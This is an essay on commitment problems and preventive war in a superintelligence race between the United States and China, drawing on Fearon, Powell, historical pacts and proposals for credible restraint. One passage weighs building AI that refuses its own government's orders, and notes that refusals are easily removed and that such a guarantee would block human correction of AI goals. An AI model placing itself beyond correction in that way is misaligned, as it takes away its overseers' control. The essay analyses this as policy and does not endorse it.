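Political scientists first studied the problem as an explanation for war. Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and a settlement could avoid the cost. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, but fighting costs each $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. As long as neither state enjoys gambling, such splits exist whatever the odds, because a settlement saves the $40 that war would waste.

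Fearon's other convincing explanation for war, besides hidden strength, is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even if they know everything about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributes disputes over indivisible prizes to this lack of trust too. If only one state can have a holy city, and each would win it half the time by fighting, they could toss a coin for it and have the same chances without a war. But the loser of the toss would still have an army and could fight for the city anyway. Two evenly matched powers could likewise toss a coin for the whole future, which would be much safer than racing for it, but neither would expect the loser to stop building AI.

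The danger is greatest when power is about to shift. A preventive war is one that a side starts now because it expects to be much weaker later. Powell's reasoning shows when a side will prefer such a war to every peaceful offer its rival can credibly make.

Suppose two sides are dividing benefits worth 1 unit a year. Each later year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units. Either side can start a war for all of it, and each side loses 1 unit by fighting. A side with an even chance of winning today can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units from war.

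Suppose the declining side's odds of winning will fall to 5 percent next year and stay there. Its rival could then get 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 units from fighting, and will not settle for less. That leaves the declining side at most 1.5 units, worth 1.35 today. Even if the rival also hands over all of this year's benefits, peace is worth only 2.35 units to the declining side, less than it expects from fighting now, so it attacks. If its odds will fall only to 30 percent, peace is worth up to 4.6 units and it has no reason to fight.

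| Declining side's position next year | Least its rival will accept then | Most that peace can offer today | Value of fighting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still has even odds | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 30% chance of winning | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 5% chance of winning | 8.5 | 2.35 | 4.0 |
| No chance, and war costs the rival nothing | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The rising side would gladly promise more, because a war today would leave it with 4 units, while a lasting even split would give each side 5. But next year it could get 8.5 units by fighting, and no court can make it keep its promise.

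Powell's general condition is that a deal fails in this way if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 units. If the declining side's odds drop to 5 percent, the amount its rival can secure rises from 4 units to 8.5, worth 7.65 today. That gain of 3.65 is more than the surplus. If the odds drop to 30 percent, the gain is 1.4, which is less than the surplus.

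The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same fall to 5 percent happened in equal steps over four years, the rising side could hand over everything it received in the meantime. Peace would then be worth up to about 4.4 units to the declining side, enough to prevent an attack. Over three years it would be worth only 3.8. An intelligence explosion is dangerous because it could compress a shift that would normally take decades into months, leaving the rising side almost no time to compensate its rival for not attacking.

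A more destructive war also makes peace easier to keep. If each side lost 2 units in a war instead of 1, the declining side would get 3 from fighting today and up to 3.25 from peace.

### Fear of the peace that follows

Fearon points out that the declining side in such a model fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and does not expect to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Even without invading, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise of restraint was not worth making because it would obviously have been unenforceable. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

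A similar problem arises when the thing being divided is a source of power. In 1939, Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Advanced chips could cause the same problem. If China received more chips from the United States as part of its share, it would be in a stronger position to demand a larger share later.

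According to Powell, Fearon showed that two states can keep bargaining peacefully if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes when a single concession changes it sharply, as when a mountain pass changes hands. In one version of Powell's model, where war destroys a fifth of everything in dispute, a concession leads to war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points at once. Few islands or mountain passes would have that effect, but enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion might.

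### When nobody can punish the winner

States often keep promises they would rather break because breaking them has consequences. Trading partners may impose sanctions, allies may leave, and other governments will be slower to sign the next treaty. These penalties only work if others are still strong enough to impose them. A power with a decisive strategic advantage would not need allies or have reason to fear sanctions, and it could take what it wanted without signing another treaty.

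Repeated dealings would not help either. People often cooperate today because they want others to cooperate with them tomorrow. Fearon gives the counterexample of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, they cannot learn to cooperate by trial and error, because whoever is shot has no chance to try again.

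The bottom row of the table describes this extreme case. Once a power can win a war without suffering any damage, it has no reason to leave its rival anything, so the most the declining side can get from peace is the 1 unit available this year. It will attack unless war would do it damage worth at least 4 of the 10 units. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, which is one reason to hope that no such attack would happen.

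A state might therefore accept a rival's superintelligence if it were certain that the rival would share the new wealth and leave it alone, but it cannot accept depending on the rival's goodwill forever. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article from Political Violence at a Glance, describes the same problem for rising states in general, where both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. A solution has to give the winner a reason to keep its promise or take away its ability to break it. The stronger side could bind itself in advance, both sides could stay able to hurt each other, or AI systems could enforce the treaty.

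A promise can still be worth something even if there is only a small chance that the winner will keep it. In Moorhouse's model, racing for 10,000 units at even odds has a utility of 2 for each power, and a guaranteed half has a utility of 3.70. Suppose both powers promise to leave the loser half but continue to race. A power that would keep its own promise gains if it thinks there is at least an 8 percent chance that its rival would do the same. The threshold is this low because keeping its promise would lower its utility by only 0.3 if it won.

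A power would need much more trust to stop racing and let the other win. It would then want at least a 54 percent chance of receiving its half, or about 71 percent if it valued resources by their square root. A power with linear values would demand near certainty in either case. Racing powers may therefore be able to exchange promises long before either would agree to stand aside, but the exchange would do little to calm the race unless each expected the other to keep its word.

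### A race that both sides might prefer to avoid

Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of a decisive advantage is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would put every other state at the developer's mercy, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy would offer little protection, since large data centres are visible to satellites. Good security could even make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the results may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly went to war.

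They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine.

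This makes cooperation look much easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Inspections wouldn't need to be perfect, because neither state would want to cheat unless it thought the other was cheating. Fearon's work on war gives this view some support. He thinks that if coordination is the only problem, two states should have little trouble avoiding a conflict that neither wants to start.

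The conclusion depends on what each government expects from winning alone. Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer a payoff of only 2 because they expect a race to bring a high risk of war, loss of control or tyranny at home. A government that trusted its own engineers and institutions might value winning alone at more than 10, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma for that government. Its leaders might also have private reasons to race. Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses a wasteful war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, and because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it for keeping the peace.

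Even if the race is a trust dilemma, that does more to discourage rivals from starting it than to make the winner share the prize. Racing is unattractive because it risks war and loss of control, but a power that has won has already escaped both. Those dangers no longer give it a reason to hand over half of what it has.

### Doubts that AI could give such an advantage

Fearon himself doubts that AI will make anyone so powerful. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's army becomes. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South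 Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against a US invasion.

To escape this threat, a power with superintelligence would need either a surprise attack that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores within a very short time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The rival could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A missile defence would have to stop weapons that change course at random, and even a perfect one would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

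Fearon allows that a decisive advantage may be possible. He says he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and he accepts that better AI could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted. That delay could be critical, because his examples of adaptation mostly involve building or moving hardware, which might take years, while an intelligence explosion might be over in months. He also warns against assuming that superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, because then no policy could protect against it.

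His argument is more convincing about territory than about space. A threat to destroy cities can deter an invasion because a country's survival is at stake. The same threat would be harder to believe over a distant galaxy. Fearon describes confrontations between nuclear powers as auctions in which the side that cares more may accept a greater risk of nuclear war. A power with a huge industrial lead might therefore leave its rival's homeland alone and still take nearly everything beyond Earth.

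If Fearon is right about homelands, the loser of a race would keep some ability to punish a broken promise. The two sides could then trust each other more, but they would also have less to gain from a deal, because losing would be less severe.

Leaders might start a preventive war even if he is right. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do rather than what it can actually do. A state that wrongly thought its nuclear forces were about to become useless might attack to prevent this. Miles Brundage, whose chapter covers the dangers of unrestrained competition, shares this worry. Sarah Kreps expects the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives to be the most dangerous, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would think the advantage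 worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

### Students bargaining while power shifts

Historians can rarely tell what leaders expected of the future, so the political scientist Dustin Tingley tested the theory in a laboratory for *The Dark Side of the Future*. He paired students anonymously. In each round, one student proposed how to split a point worth a dollar, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. A rejection stood for war. Both students lost 0.2 points and entered a lottery whose winner received the full point in every remaining round. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent from the second round on.

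Each round had a 30 percent chance of leading to another for half of the students and a 70 percent chance for the rest. The theory predicts less cooperation when another round is more likely, because a longer future gives the responder more to lose from the coming shift in power. In many other games, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

With a 70 percent chance of continuing, responders should reject every first offer, because rejecting is worth about 2.13 points to them and accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the proposer offers the whole point. With a 30 percent chance, proposers should offer 0.73 points and responders should accept.

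Each group had 36 students, who played everyone else in their session and then did so again. The second time, when they knew the game better, students with the longer expected future rejected 63 percent of first offers, and the others rejected 51 percent. A gap this large could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The evidence is stronger for offers of at least half a point, where the rejection rates were 61 and 45 percent.

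These figures are far from the 100 percent and 0 percent that the theory predicts, partly because proposers were too greedy. In the group with the shorter future, their average offer was only 0.63 in the repetition, so many responders were right to reject what they were offered. The average had risen from 0.56 the first time, which suggests that proposers were slowly learning what responders would accept.

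Tingley's experiment supports the idea that people will sometimes pay to fight because they expect to be weaker later. It does not show how large a shift in power is needed to cause this, because the shift was the same for both groups. Nor does it show how a government would behave with millions of lives at stake. But it does imply that caring more about the distant future could make conflict more likely in a race to superintelligence. A government that thought only about the next few years would have less reason to attack a rival that was about to overtake it.

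### The German-Soviet pact

On August 23, 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other for ten years. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them. It assigned Finland, Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet Union and Lithuania to Germany, and planned to split Poland roughly along the Narew, Vistula and San rivers. According to Powell, one of Hitler's main motives was to isolate Poland by making Britain less likely to fight.

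For a while the bargain worked. Both powers invaded Poland that September, and Germany then traded its claim to most of Lithuania for more of Poland. The Soviet Union sent Germany grain and oil in return for machinery and weapons. Each side could see what the other had taken, and neither needed an outside enforcer because each had something to lose from a breach. Germany wanted to avoid a two-front war, and Stalin wanted time to rearm.

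After Germany defeated France in June 1940, it no longer faced a large army on its western border. Hitler began preparing to attack the Soviet Union that summer and signed the invasion order on December 18. Three weeks later, Germany sold its claim to the last strip of Lithuania to the Soviet Union for $7.5 million. Soviet supplies kept arriving until German troops crossed the border on June 22, 1941, 22 months after the two powers signed their nonaggression pact.

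The Nazi-Soviet pact shows that two rivals that hated each other could agree on shares and deliver them. It also shows that a record of good behaviour may reveal little about a partner's intentions, since Germany was still settling details of the division after it had decided to destroy the Soviet Union. Hitler's mistaken belief that he had a decisive advantage was enough to end the deal, and he had lost the war four years later.

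The Nazi-Soviet pact is weaker evidence that a shift in power breaks treaties between powers that meant to keep them. Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s, and Powell notes that his early plan was to defeat France and then turn on the Soviet Union. The victory over France may have affected when Hitler broke the pact more than whether he broke it. A power that did not want to conquer its rival might have kept its word after the same shift in power.

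### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and expected to lose it. Powell's theory suggests that it should therefore have considered a preventive war, and some Americans did call for one. But the government neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to stop building a bomb, and the Soviets tested their first one on August 29, 1949.

It is encouraging that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, but it may have been too weak to do so. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. In 1948, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, so the government believed it had more time than it did. Moral objections and exhaustion after the Second World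 War also made an attack unattractive. Historians cannot say which of these reasons would have been enough on its own, and superintelligence might remove the military ones.

Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended but before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether duty to future generations required them to start a war "at the most propitious moment". Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different cause of war, one that does not require a shift in power. If two sides have to spend more on guarding the peace than a war would cost them, at least one of them may prefer to fight. A division of the future that required huge armies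 to protect it forever could therefore fail even if the balance of power never changed.

The United States also tried to negotiate. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working.

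The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come before the controls. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans kept their weapons, and trust them to disarm at the end. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm first and then trust Stalin to let the inspectors in. The commission approved the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

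Whichever side moved first would have given up something it could not easily get back. But a better order of steps might still have failed. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority by August 1945 and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse. The two governments were also bargaining over a weapon that one of them already had, whereas rivals in an AI race could try to agree before either has superintelligence.

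## How the stronger side could bind itself

A power that is clearly ahead may want to limit what it could later do to its rival, because a frightened rival might attack while it still can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They think restraint would serve the United States' own interests by sparing it a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it somewhat less able to win a nuclear war.

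Restraint in this sense is much less than dividing the future, because a winner could leave its rival's territory and government alone and still take everything else. In Moorhouse's model, the loser of a race drops from 10 units to 1. If the loser could count on keeping its 10 units, an even race would be worth about 316 units to each power instead of 100, and a deal on shares would still have a surplus of nearly 9,400 units. But a rival that doubts it will survive has no reason to believe it will receive half the galaxies, so the stronger side must first make its restraint believable.

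### New power and new leaders

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest identify is the power shift problem, which is that a penalty or a good record may mean little once a country has become far more powerful. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States today, but might be trivial after AI had multiplied its economy many times over. Similarly, a country that has respected its neighbours' borders for decades did so when other states could punish it, so its record may not show how it would act once they no longer could.

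The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. In models of signalling, each state usually has a fixed "type", here restrained or aggressive, which its rival cannot observe. But a real government can get new leaders or change its mind under the same ones. The United States joined a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, after electing a new president. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so a rival may assume that even well-meaning leaders would come to want more.

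### Signals that an aggressive state can copy

A costly signal is an action that makes a promise more believable because it requires a sacrifice or would make breaking the promise hurt whoever made it. Patell and Guest use a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
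| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it gets some or all of the cost back | Leaving assets with a third party |

The appendices to the paper model each signal as a game. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and State B must decide whether to attack first. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war now. If B waits and A tramples it, B loses 100. An aggressive A would gain 50 from trampling B, while a restrained A would gain nothing. If B waits and A leaves it alone, both get 0.

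Sunk costs cannot reassure B. If A is restrained, it would give up at most 10 to avoid the war, but if it is aggressive, it would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50 by trampling B. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them however it behaves.

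Tying hands can work if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait for its advantage and break its word for a net gain of 20. With a penalty of 50 or more, it has nothing to gain by breaking its word. In general, the signal works if

V ≤ m,

where V is what an aggressive state would gain from trampling its rival and m is the penalty for doing so. Reducible costs work under the same condition, with m as the amount the state would fail to recover.

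Both kinds of state would make such a promise, so B would not learn which kind it faced. B could still hold off, because even an aggressive A would keep its word. An aggressive A would rather fight at once than make the promise only if the penalty were at least 60 and it thought that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as fighting now, perhaps because B might catch up. Only then would B learn that A was aggressive.

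B is harder to reassure if A's type can shift. Suppose B trusts A's present leaders but thinks there is a chance p that A will have become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. B then loses an average of 100p by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it waits only if p is at most 10 percent. The appendix presents this as a threat to tying hands, but a penalty larger than V would stop newly aggressive leaders too. Changes of leadership matter if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders want dominance more than anyone expected when the two sides set the penalty.

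The usual penalties for breaking a promise are almost certainly too small to bind the stronger side. A government that breaks a public promise can lose the trust of its voters and of other countries. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they thought the country had gained by it, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think leaders would still have some reason to keep the promise, since most would rather run an admired country than a hated empire, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

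### Giving up the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes it very hard or impossible for a power to crush its rivals later, even if it wants to. It would avoid both obstacles because the rival would no longer need to guess what the leaders wanted or what they would give up. In one version, the United States would build AI that could not design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. In another, its AI would have these abilities but would refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, even on the government's orders.

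Nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Users often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Here the developer's own government might try this, and it would have the model weights. Anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to remove its refusals, so an adversary would need to know that nobody had altered the model after inspectors checked it.

The adversary would also need to know that the United States had no other powerful AI hidden. That might require tracking most of the advanced chips in the country. It is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, and harder when the United States also wants to stop inspectors from learning how its best systems work.

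Even if an AI perfectly obeyed a ban on weapons work, the ban might not be enough, because ordinary research can have military uses. An AI that designed better batteries, sensors and factories could make its owner's army unbeatable without working on a weapon. If the stronger side promised to forgo all such research, it would give up much of what makes superintelligence valuable.

Because AI systems help build their successors, a guarantee that AI will respect other countries' sovereignty would last only if each generation refused to help build one without it. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and possibly dangerous. AI safety depends partly on people being able to correct an AI's goals, which the guarantee would have to prevent. A method for making AI respect other countries' sovereignty forever could also make it serve a dictator forever.

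### Steps that governments could take now

Patell and Guest suggest that several weak measures together might reassure an adversary even if none would alone. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers define how an AI should behave. The United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, so its AI would be following an existing commitment. Officials could remove the text, but rules requiring audits and a public process for changes would make removal slower and easier to notice. Chips that limit what AI systems can do might be harder to bypass but could take several years to develop.

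Other measures would make it harder for a president to launch a surprise attack alone. American presidents have often used force without asking Congress first, reporting it within 48 hours and relying on a law that allows up to 60 days of fighting. In some cases, such as the 2011 air strikes on Libya, the government argued that the operation was too limited for the 60-day rule to apply. Congress could insist on being consulted beforehand, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to an attack by AI-designed drones, which could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

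Secret operations leave a bigger gap. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees of Congress about a covert action, but exceptions could keep most of their members uninformed indefinitely. The Defense Department can also restrict information about its most secret weapons programmes to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest propose closing these loopholes for weapons developed with AI. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and conducting regular diplomacy, which would help the United States see whether its rival was becoming more frightened.

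Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for AI-derived superweapons, Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to acquire some. A later Congress could also repeal these laws if they lost majority support. They are more useful for slowing a rash decision than for stopping a government determined to dominate.

### Hostages, locks and tripwires

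The paper's more speculative proposals are meant to create a penalty large enough to satisfy V ≤ m, or to lock the weapons themselves. In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Money would be a poor choice because, if it were returned after ten years, the United States could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which could stay in a foreign country indefinitely while Americans used them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival.

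By Moorhouse's numbers, a winner that held all 10,000 units and had promised half to its rival would gain 5,000 by breaking its word. The deposit would have to be worth at least 5,000 units to make that unprofitable, but each power has only 10 today, so even everything the United States now owns would be far too little. The deposit could grow with the economy, but then the United States would have to keep adding to it after becoming strong enough to refuse. The United States might also recapture the chips, though it would have to strike its rival and the host country at the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips.

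Active shields, which Drexler proposed in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can be used only for defence. A shield might fire only after detecting an enemy attack, so its owner could not use it to launch a surprise attack. An adversary would have to be sure that the restriction was real, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States had few unrestricted weapons. The sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, since the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons and the enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

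A simpler restriction would be a missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace, since it would only need to track its location. However, the United States could not use a missile with this restriction to retaliate against China. It would probably accept the restriction on some new weapons but not on the nuclear forces that protect it.

Automatic degradation would punish an attack without anyone having to decide to. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected that the United States had struck first. But an enemy might try to trigger the switch with forged evidence, and the United States could build new data centres without it. Patell and Guest compare the idea to the "snapback" in the Iran deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany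 used it in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The proposal relies on a physical switch because a penalty that is automatic on paper still depends on somebody carrying it out.

Patell and Guest say that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these three arrangements today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should. They present the arrangements as options for a time when the danger of a preventive war seems much greater.

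### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest think it would take a great deal of political effort, and probably technical breakthroughs, to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample others. But a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and what the United States would do with it.

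In the earlier example, B attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 percent. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that A would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that A would then trample B. The combined chance is 12.5 percent, so B attacks. A modest package of laws and pledges that lowered the third chance to 39 percent would bring the total below 10 percent and prevent the war. If B were certain that A would gain a decisive advantage, A would have to lower the third chance from 50 percent to 10.

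A rival may also expect to catch up eventually. The United States would then have to make its restraint believable for only a few years, and an escrow that returned the assets after a fixed period might be enough.

This is the most useful result in the paper, but the doubt may not last. Each more capable model could make a decisive advantage seem more likely, and the same laws and pledges would then reassure a rival less. A rival may also overestimate American abilities, as Mueller warned. And the 10 percent threshold depends on how much B would lose in a war. If B thought it could stop A's project by sabotaging a few data centres and lose only 2 instead of 10, it would attack at any risk above 2 percent.

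A promise to share would be harder to make believable than a promise not to attack. A country with its own army and nuclear weapons keeps its territory if its rival does nothing, but it gets its share of new resources only if the winner keeps allowing it, possibly for centuries.

### Winning first and sharing afterwards

Some American writers would postpone the bargain until their side had almost won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He thought an early treaty would be too unstable, because a lead of a few months could be decisive and either side could gain one by secretly breaking the treaty. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years instead. Once their victory was clear, they would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee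 of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would use AI "to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer to share AI's benefits (the carrot) with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. More and more countries would join, leaving the remaining adversaries so isolated that they would be better off giving up the contest.

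These plans reverse Moorhouse's timing. In his model, the most China can get falls from 9,900 of the 10,000 units at even odds to 880 once the United States has a 99 percent chance of winning. China would then accept little more than 1 unit, so its share would depend almost entirely on American generosity. Aschenbrenner might not see this as a flaw, because he wants a safe American victory rather than a fair division.

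Aschenbrenner does give the United States a selfish reason to make the offer, which is to avoid a standoff or a last-minute attack on its data centres. But this reason lasts only as long as China can do serious damage. He expects a limited period before one side gains a permanent lead, during which its rivals will have a strong incentive to disable its computing clusters. A Chinese government that learned it was about to lose would also have to decide within months, or less, whether to trust an offer that nobody could enforce.

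China would also have to decide which offer it was getting. Aschenbrenner promises non-interference, but Amodei's coalition would promote democracy, and *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes using the same technology to defeat censorship in autocracies. The Communist Party would see that as an attempt to remove it from power. A promise of restraint is supposed to settle whether the losing government would survive, and these two plans, from the same country and four months apart, differ on that.

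### What Amodei proposes in 2026

Amodei's essays from 2026 put more weight on containing autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he argues that a democratic coalition with the most powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies and limit how they used AI against their own people. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. He also raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be acceptable once powerful AI exists. Even a stable balance between several AI powers worries him, because each could repress its own population without much fear of revolt. A division that left China's government in charge of half the future would therefore fail by his standards even if both sides kept to it.

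In a policy essay in June, Amodei described how the coalition would work. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to outsiders. They would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, every country would eventually join. The offer is more definite than in 2024 because it lists members' benefits and obligations. China would have to change how it governs to accept the offer, which gives it no share if it refuses.

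By September, Amodei had come to think that AI was advancing too fast to be safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan that ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the United States should work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei now wants some cooperation before anyone has won, which Aschenbrenner thought fanciful, but the cooperation is on safety and leaves the American lead in place.

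Beijing's first reaction was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Stan notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as White House policy. Patell and Guest expected this kind of confusion. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Reassurances from Washington may therefore have to compete with what the heads of American AI companies say.

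The stronger side's lead may be the main obstacle to a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use trade threats to get a mutual slowdown. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to the June plan because, if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules that stop at the coalition's borders cannot contain it. The institute wants the United Nations to help check the most dangerous systems.

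### Victors who limited their own power

*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, makes the best historical argument that a winner might keep such a promise. The book examines what the leading states did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. Ikenberry argues that building an order can be in the winner's interest. When the winner joins institutions that limit how it uses its power, weaker states stop resisting because they no longer fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The winner no longer has to coerce them constantly, and the institutions may keep serving its interests after its power has declined.

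After the defeat of Napoleon in 1815, Britain and its allies agreed to consult one another about threats to the peace. They admitted France to these consultations in 1818. Ikenberry thinks the arrangement bound its members only loosely, partly because most of them were not democracies and their promises depended on individual rulers.

In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson tried to tie the United States to Europe through the League of Nations. The Senate rejected the treaty that created the League that November and again the following March, so the League began without the United States, its main sponsor. Wilson was sincere, but he could not win the Senate's approval, so his promise did not help the countries that had relied on it.

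The settlement after 1945 went furthest in binding the stronger side. The United States helped create the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and later NATO, and it stationed troops in Europe, which made its promises of protection more believable. Its allies could lobby in Washington and follow American debates in the newspapers. Ikenberry argues that this openness makes a democracy's commitments easier to trust. If so, an American promise to China might be more believable than a Chinese promise to the United States, which would make an equal exchange of promises harder to arrange.

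Realist critics, who think that power explains more than institutions do, doubt that the institutions restrained the United States. Randall Schweller, reviewing the book in 2001, gave more credit to the Soviet threat, which made the United States need its allies. The United States often ignored rules that became inconvenient. It stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without consulting its partners, rejected a ruling by the International Court of Justice over Nicaragua in 1986, and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. Ikenberry's strongest evidence against the critics is that the alliances survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. The United States then had no equal, yet its allies did not arm against it and it did not try to subjugate them.

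History offers better evidence that a stronger side will bind itself to friends and defeated enemies than to rivals. In 1945, the United States bound itself to Britain and France, and soon afterwards to the parts of Germany and Japan it had occupied and reformed. It made no comparable commitment to the Soviet Union, which relied on the Red Army to hold its share of Europe.

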